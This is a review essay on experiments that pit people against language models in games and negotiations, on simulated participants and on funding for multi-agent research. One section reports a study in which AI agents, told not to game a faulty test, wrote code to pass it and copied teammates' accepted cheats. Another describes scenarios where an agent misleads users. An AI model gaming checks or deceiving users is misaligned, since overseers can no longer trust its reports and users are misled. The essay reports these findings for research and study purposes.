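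Calling the other player a person or an AI in the prompt tests whether that label changes the model's answer. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, nobody received the offers, so no person or AI could refuse one, and the model could not learn from the reply. The prompts also don't describe how the other AI plays or who gets its money, both of which may matter to people. By contrast, the instructions in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) explain that the model decides on behalf of another participant.

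An experiment with live players shows how much a bare label can miss. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) had 1,395 people bid for a prize of 100 points in an auction where both bidders paid their final bid but only the higher bidder won. The opponent was either another person or one of two neural networks (not language models) that had learned from human bidding. Ferraz and Houf varied what they told participants about the opponent separately from who the opponent was, without ever lying to them.

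Describing the opponent as an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered the typical price by 8.8 points, while calling it only "an AI" had no detectable effect. Playing against either network lowered the price by a further 9.3 points, whatever description participants had read. A prompt that only names the opponent could at best reproduce the effect of the description, and would miss the effect of the opponent's actual play.

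Changing the label may also change the simulated person. When researchers randomly assign real people to two sets of instructions, the two groups are alike on average. A model has no fixed person behind its answers, so a prompt that mentions an AI partner might produce answers typical of someone younger or more interested in technology. For this reason, *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) recommends treating simulated experiments as observational studies by default. Researchers can reduce the problem by specifying the simulated person's relevant traits in the prompt. They can also check whether the simulated person has changed by measuring something the treatment could not affect, such as the person's stated age.

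Models may also differ from people in how they react to a machine's moves. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used data from 411 people who had each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 bots with exploitable patterns. Four models then played the same bots. The strongest models won more often than people and beat more complicated opponents. The researchers also searched for short programs that could predict each player's next move. The best one for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed record of the opponent's habits than the best one for people.

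A simulated participant based on such a model would probably work out a machine partner's strategy faster than a person would. But rock-paper-scissors is a game of pure conflict, and this gap may not exist in games where both sides can gain.

### The same conversations with simulated and real users

The most direct test keeps the machine and the situation the same and replaces only the human. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* reports 2,000 conversations in which GPT-4o played both an AI agent and its user, and a parallel experiment in which 290 Americans talked to an agent with the same settings. (The stated design, with 100 combinations and ten conversations for each, would give only 1,000.)

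Two of the five scenarios were negotiations between a job candidate and an AI hiring manager over salary and starting date. In the "high-stakes" version, one side lost a point for every point the other gained. In the "low-stakes" version, the starting date was worth up to 2,400 points to the manager but only 800 to the candidate, so both could gain from a trade. If the candidate agreed to start in August instead of June in return for an extra $5,000, worth 1,500 points to either side, the candidate gained 700 points and the manager 900.

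In the other three scenarios, the agent had a reason to mislead the user. It might hide that a cheaper laptop would do, exaggerate what an entrepreneur had in common with a possible partner, or play down travel restrictions during a disease outbreak. The main text and the appendix assign the labels "Public Image" and "Emotion" to the last two scenarios in opposite order.

The researchers varied five traits of the agent, including warmth, expertise and transparency (showing the user some of its reasoning). They prompted the simulated users to be high or low in extraversion and agreeableness, and measured those traits in the real users with a questionnaire.

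In the simulated job negotiations, the user's personality mattered most and the agent's traits made little difference. With real users, the agent's traits had the strongest effects in all five scenarios, and transparency mattered most among those traits. A language model scored truthfulness and goal achievement in both experiments.

| Trait and result | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
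| Extraversion: points in the high-stakes negotiation | Higher | Higher |
| Transparency: goal achievement in "Emotion" | Higher | Higher |
| Agreeableness: points in both negotiations | Lower | No clear effect |
| Transparency: points in the high-stakes negotiation | No clear effect | Lower |
| Transparency: points in the low-stakes negotiation | No clear effect | Higher |
| Transparency: agent's truthfulness in the laptop sale | Lower | Higher |

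Real users' ratings also disagreed with the language model's scores. In the laptop sale, the model scored the agent as more truthful when it was transparent, but users who saw the agent's reasoning rated it as less truthful, perhaps because they noticed that it had a motive to mislead them. In "Public Image", the model scored a warmer agent higher on achieving its goals, but users rated both their own success and the agent's truthfulness lower. Researchers who simulated the users and relied on a model for scoring would have missed this distrust.

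The personality results are weak evidence against simulation. Of the 290 real users, 265 scored high on agreeableness, so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of that trait. The prompts also made the simulated personalities cruder than real ones, for example by listing habits such as avoiding social interactions and seeming distant for an introvert.

Transparency is a fairer comparison, because the researchers controlled it in the same way for both kinds of user. But each scenario had only 58 real users, divided among several versions of the agent. The researchers planned on 13 people per group to detect a transparency effect of half a standard deviation, while a standard calculation gives about 63. Their method estimates the strength of each link but does not test whether chance could explain it. Small groups produce large apparent effects by chance, and this may have made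 the agent's traits look more important to the real users than to the far more numerous simulated ones. Any single reversal in the table could therefore be due to chance. The experiment gives good reason to check the simulation before trusting it, but it cannot establish exactly where the simulation fails.

### Correcting a simulation with human data

A model that matches human players in one experiment can't be assumed to replace them in the next. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for replacing people entirely. The model must not have learned from the experiments that researchers use to test it, and its errors must not distort the quantity they want to estimate. If the model has learned from those experiments, its success on them will exaggerate how well it does elsewhere. Such learning is hard to rule out for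 games as famous as the prisoner's dilemma.

The second condition can fail even when the errors are small. Suppose simulated participants cooperate 5 points too often with a person and 5 points too rarely with a machine. Their average error is zero, but they overstate the drop in cooperation with machines by 10 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled data with 90 per cent accuracy, but estimates based on the labels were off by roughly 30 per cent. The estimates' 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

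Hullman and colleagues therefore regard uncorrected simulation as exploratory. It can expose confusing instructions or help researchers choose which of many designs to try on people, but even here it produces many false leads. In a comparison with 156 published experiments, models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83 per cent of effects that were not significant in people. A significant result from a model with both rates would be almost no evidence that people would behave the same way.

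A simulation can support firmer conclusions if researchers combine it with a smaller human sample. They need people's actual choices, the model's predictions for those same people, and its predictions for a much larger group from the same population. The corrected average is then:

human average − λ × (average prediction for the people in the sample − average prediction for the larger group)

Suppose 200 people cooperate 45 per cent of the time. The model predicts 60 per cent for them and 58 per cent for 10,000 others. If λ is 1, the corrected estimate is 45 − (60 − 58) = 43 per cent. The model's predictions are 15 points too high, but that error appears in both averages and cancels out. The remaining 2-point difference suggests that these 200 people were slightly more cooperative than the population they came from. Researchers choose λ according to how closely the predictions follow real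 choices. If the predictions are worthless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the people alone.

The gain depends on the correlation, ρ, between predicted and actual choices. With unlimited simulated data, a sample of *n* people estimates the average as precisely as *n* / (1 − ρ²) people would without the model. A correlation of 0.7 would nearly double the effective sample, but one of 0.35 would add only 14 per cent. A model that gives every participant the same answer adds nothing, so the lack of variety that Teo found also reduces the gain here.

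Actual gains have been modest. One team combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, and the combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions alone. Another team achieved gains of up to 14 per cent in two social surveys. Hullman and colleagues point out that a human sample large enough to measure the model's errors may be large enough to answer the research question without the model.

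For games between people and machines, the human sample has to consist of people who played against the machine. Data from games between people would correct a different error, because the model may predict those games well and still predict poorly how people treat a machine. Players in a repeated game also react to each other, so their moves are not independent observations. Researchers would have to compare the results of whole matches, counting a hundred rounds between one person and one model as a single observation.

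## Should research give more weight to mixed groups?

Recruiting people to play against a machine is slow and expensive, and simulated participants can't yet replace them. Whether the expense is worthwhile depends partly on how often people will deal with AI agents. If agents mostly negotiate and work with one another, researchers can learn a lot from cheap experiments without people, but those experiments don't show how people behave when they deal with AI.

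### The case for studying agents among themselves

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon have to interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this field, published the 44-author report. Hammond and colleagues expect agents to interact more often because firms and armed forces are adopting them, agents that act without waiting for a person have a competitive advantage, and a company that has paid to train one model can run millions of copies of it.

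Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways a group of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete, such as rival sellers, may collude. Making each agent faithful to its own user does not solve this, because the users may want incompatible things. Errors that would be tolerable in one system can also build up as they pass through a network, and a group may acquire a dangerous ability that none of its members has. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, likewise argues that agents that are safe individually are often not safe as a group.

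If that is right, an experiment with one person and one model would miss these failures, as would a test of a single model. To observe them, researchers need groups of agents, which can be very large if they include no people.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used this advantage to study whether agents copy one another's cheating. The agents had nothing to divide and no competing interests, so the study tests social influence rather than cooperation. It covers 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in.

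Each agent received a programming task with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report the problem if they could not complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work.

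With so many agents available, Vaid could change one detail at a time. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat was accepted than afterwards. With the warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled as accepted.

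The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network, which left 191 agents free to choose. The share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but was only 12 per cent by the end when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

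The same experiment with people in the free places would need 2,292 participants, about as many as Ju and Aral recruited to make advertisements. It would still produce only 12 independent results, because members of the same network influence one another.

However, size does not make the findings general. Cheating spread through the networks on one programming problem, but every agent followed the rule on the other. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

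The first cheating did not require a group either. In the teams, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Testing one agent with that sentence would therefore have shown that agents were willing to cheat, but not how cheating spread.

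Vaid explains the spread with psychological research on how people follow a group's norms, but no people took part. A firm that uses such agents would want to know whether a human colleague could stop the cheating. The warnings suggest that a person who checks the work a day later might be too late, but agents might take a person's warning more seriously than another agent's. Putting a few people into the same networks would test both.

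### The case for keeping people in the group

According to CTV News, OpenAI announced in 2026 that its models had more than one billion active users and more than two million business customers. Most of this use is probably ordinary assistance, so the figures don't show how many people bargain or share work with a model that serves somebody else. But use on this scale makes it likely that when one side brings an agent to a negotiation, the other side will often still be a person.

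The shift to machines dealing with machines, which the 2020 agenda forecast, is also incomplete. Schmidt Sciences is funding a large new programme on groups of agents, yet its *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* states that most current cases involve teams of agents run by a single person or organisation. Systems in which agents serve many parties are only beginning to appear.

Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) offer a better argument for mixed experiments than sheer numbers. In *Human-machine social systems*, they argue that nobody can deduce how a mixed group will behave from the behaviour of people or machines alone. They cite an experiment in which people and bots trained on human behaviour had to form groups. The mixed groups did worse than both the all-human and the all-bot groups, whereas averaging the two would have predicted a result in between.

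Tsvetkova and colleagues explain how this can happen. A machine acts differently from the person it replaces, which can change the result even if nobody notices. People who know or suspect that a machine is present may then change how they behave, towards one another as well as towards the machine. In one experiment they describe, bots that made slightly random choices helped a network of people coordinate faster. The bots also reduced conflicts between people elsewhere in the network, even when participants knew they were dealing with machines.

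A machine's influence can also be harmful. A few hidden bots that always cooperate can increase cooperation if they are spread widely through a network, but people become more likely to exploit cooperators when they see many around them. Chinese students responded similarly to the GPT-4 agents that always cooperated with them.

Some of these effects appear only over time. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to give way to each other. The researchers varied the automatic braking and steering, then turned them off and kept observing the drivers. They found effects on how drivers reciprocated each other's concessions, which they would have missed if they had measured only the pair's immediate performance. An experiment with only two models could not have found these effects, because they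 concern how people treat each other after a machine has helped them.

Most of the machines in the 2024 review by Tsvetkova and colleagues are much simpler than language models. Tsvetkova and colleagues also chose examples to illustrate their argument instead of searching the literature systematically, so their review shows that mixed groups can behave unexpectedly but not how often they do.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Tsvetkova and colleagues want researchers to also study how machines interact with each other. Hammond and colleagues list trust between people and AI among their concerns and ask for studies of how well simulations match real use. In practice, the two camps disagree about which experiments to fund next.

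### What funders are paying for

The Cooperative AI Foundation has given some attention to people in its past grants. Of the 17 grants in its published lists, which run to December 2024 and July 2025, four are for research that, according to their summaries, involves or could involve people.

| Grant to researchers at | Sum | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | $500,000 | Judge whether agents helped or hindered one another |
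| Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Take part in conversations that test models' cooperation |
| Michigan | $347,424 | May appear alongside AI agents in mixed-motive settings |
| Harvard | $213,707 | Negotiate with help from AI, in teams that include humanitarian negotiators |

Three of these are among the four largest grants on the lists. But people play very different roles in the funded projects, and only the one at Washington and Berkeley is clearly about language models cooperating with people in conversation.

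The Cooperative AI Foundation's later guidelines leave less room for experiments in which one person faces one model. Its *Research Grants 2025* describes a typical problem as one with several artificial agents, or several people and at least one artificial agent. A customer haggling with a company's chatbot might qualify, since there are human interests on both sides. However, its *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, which covers tools that help groups of people agree, states that the foundation does not expect to fund work on cooperation between individual people and AI systems.

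In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners moved further towards funding research on agents alone. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers grants of up to $1 million each for work on large populations of agents. Its four areas are realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, the systems that let agents identify and trust one another, and oversight. People appear in the research agenda mainly as overseers, and none of the four areas covers how people behave when they deal with agents.

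The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes work on AI that helps people cooperate with one another. It also excludes simple repeated games unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents with tools and lasting memory. Most prisoner's dilemma experiments with language models would fail that test, whether the models played against people or each other.

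The funders leave some topics out because other programmes already cover them, so these exclusions don't mean that they think people are unimportant. In *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026), the foundation's chair, Gillian Hadfield, calls for AI that achieves cooperation "with and for humans". But a researcher who wants to study how people respond to somebody else's agent will have to look elsewhere for money, or add people to a project about something else.

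Dividing the budget by a fixed ratio would not solve this, because whether a study needs people depends on its conclusion. Vaid needs no human participants to show that a label spreads cheating among agents, but a study would need them to show that customers will trust a company's agent. Many researchers draw conclusions about people from experiments that include none, so there is a good case for more mixed studies, even if they remain a minority.

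### Three pairs under the same rules

Tsvetkova and colleagues recommend directly comparing human-only, mixed and machine-only groups, and comparing known bots with hidden ones. A single simple experiment can cover all three groups by having people play people, people play models, and models play models, with the same payoffs, instructions and number of rounds. Crandall and colleagues tested all three pairings in 2017 with their learning program, though they hid the partner's identity. Few experiments with language models have included all three.

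Let C(a, b) be the share of moves in which a player of type *a* cooperates with a partner of type *b*, where H is a human and M is a model. The three kinds of pair give four numbers, because the human and the model in a mixed pair can cooperate at different rates. The percentages in this table are invented.

| | Partner is a person | Partner is a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Person's cooperation** | C(H, H) = 60% | C(H, M) = 50% |
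| **Model's cooperation** | C(M, H) = 80% | C(M, M) = 95% |

The effect of who the player is comes from comparing the rows. With a human partner, the model cooperates 20 points more than a person does, and with a model partner, 45 points more. The average player effect is

P = ½ {[C(M, H) − C(H, H)] + [C(M, M) − C(H, M)]} = ½ (20 + 45) = 32.5 points.

The effect of who the partner is comes from comparing the columns. People cooperate 10 points less with a model than with a person, which is the machine penalty, while models cooperate 15 points more with a model. The average partner effect is

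Q = ½ {[C(H, M) − C(H, H)] + [C(M, M) − C(M, H)]} = ½ (−10 + 15) = 2.5 points.

An experiment with parallel groups measures only C(H, H) and C(M, M). The difference between them is 35 points, and adding the two formulas shows that it always equals P + Q. The experiment therefore can't separate the two effects, however many games the researchers run. They should also report the machine penalty separately, because Q can be small even when people are reluctant to cooperate with a machine. Here, the models' preference for one another outweighs that reluctance.

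The same four numbers test the claim that nobody can deduce a mixed group's behaviour from the other groups. Averaging the all-human and all-model pairs gives 77.5 per cent, but the mixed pairs cooperate in only 65 per cent of moves. The shortfall of 12.5 points is half of

C(H, H) + C(M, M) − C(H, M) − C(M, H).

The average correctly predicts the result for mixed pairs if this expression is zero, but if it is far from zero, only an experiment with mixed pairs can show what that result is.

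In a repeated game, these averages also reflect how each side responded to the other's earlier moves. A model that retaliates will look less cooperative when it plays people who defect. Researchers should therefore report first moves separately, since players make them before they have anything to respond to.

Researchers can then vary **disclosure** to separate people's response to what the machine is from their response to how it plays. Half of the participants learn whether their partner is a person or a model, and the other half learn only that it could be either. The gap C(H, H) − C(H, M) reflects the partner's behaviour in both halves, but in the informed half it also reflects knowing what the partner is. Subtracting the uninformed half's gap from the informed half's gives the effect of that knowledge.

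The Chinese experiment with GPT-4 agents allows this calculation. For the always-cooperative agents, the gap was 0.52 standard deviations with disclosure and 0.19 without, so knowledge would account for 0.33. But with 144 students in each group, the margin of error is about as large as that difference, so a more precise estimate would require a bigger experiment.

Researchers should test conversation the same way, by measuring the gap with and without it to see whether talking closes the gap. This requires both human pairs who can talk and human pairs who can't. Anwar and Georgalos's experiment lacked the second group.

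### What such an experiment would cost

Pairs of models are cheap to run. The number of people needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. A standard calculation suggests that, with one decision per person, a study would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a seven-point gap like the one in Dvorak's prisoner's dilemma.

Testing whether conversation removes the gap takes many more participants, because researchers have to compare two gaps, each with its own error. They would need about 1,600 people in each of four groups, or 6,400 in all. Varying disclosure as well would double the total. At $10 each, 6,400 people would cost $64,000, well below the $300,000 limit for the smaller grants in the 2026 call. That is a large expense for one university laboratory but not for the field.

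Researchers can reduce these numbers by having each person play several matches, since an average of many decisions varies less than a single decision. They then have to randomise the order of partners, because people who have just played a machine may treat the next person differently.

### Consent and deception

Researchers can hide a partner's identity without lying by telling participants, before they agree to take part, that they may meet a person or a language model and will not always know which. Participants also need to know who will receive the model's earnings and whether an outside company will process what they write.

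Conversation makes it harder to hide a partner's identity honestly. If a participant asks "Are you human?", an agent told to pass as a person must lie or dodge. It would be better to forbid both sides from discussing who they are and to tell participants so in advance. Many would still guess what their partner is, as nearly everyone who worked with the AI did in Ju and Aral's experiment. Researchers should ask for a guess at the end and treat comparisons between "hidden" partners with caution if most guesses are right.

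Outside the laboratory, people can't easily give consent in advance. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that researchers might use hidden bots only where such bots already operate, and have them do nothing unusual or harmful. They acknowledge that users may object even then. An experiment on an ordinary marketplace could make someone lose a real sale, so it would need stricter limits than a game played for points.

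### Models that disappear before publication

By the time Dvorak and colleagues published their results in 2025, few people used anything like the early version of ChatGPT they had tested. The foundation warns in its 2025 guidelines that research is less likely to be relevant to future systems if it depends heavily on properties that will probably change in the next generation.

All research on language models has this problem, but it may be worse in experiments without people. When a developer replaces a model, both players in a model–model study change, but only one player in a mixed pair does. People's habits will change too, but probably more slowly. Vaid's results with Claude Opus 5.5 show that a finding can completely fail to carry over from one model to another.

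Researchers can keep their findings about people useful for longer by varying the agent's behaviour as well as the model it runs on. They could randomly assign people to an agent that always cooperates, one that cooperates only if the person does, or one that sometimes breaks a promise. A finding about how people treat unconditional cooperators could still be useful after GPT-4 is retired, as long as people recognise the same behaviour in its successor.

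Including the same open-weight model in every new experiment would also help. Anyone can download and store such a model, so its developer can't withdraw it. If people cooperate with the stored model in 50 per cent of moves this year and 60 per cent in two years' time, under the same rules and with similar participants, people's behaviour has probably changed, because the model is the same. If they cooperate with a newer model in 70 per cent of moves in the later sessions, the extra 10 points reflect the difference between the two models.
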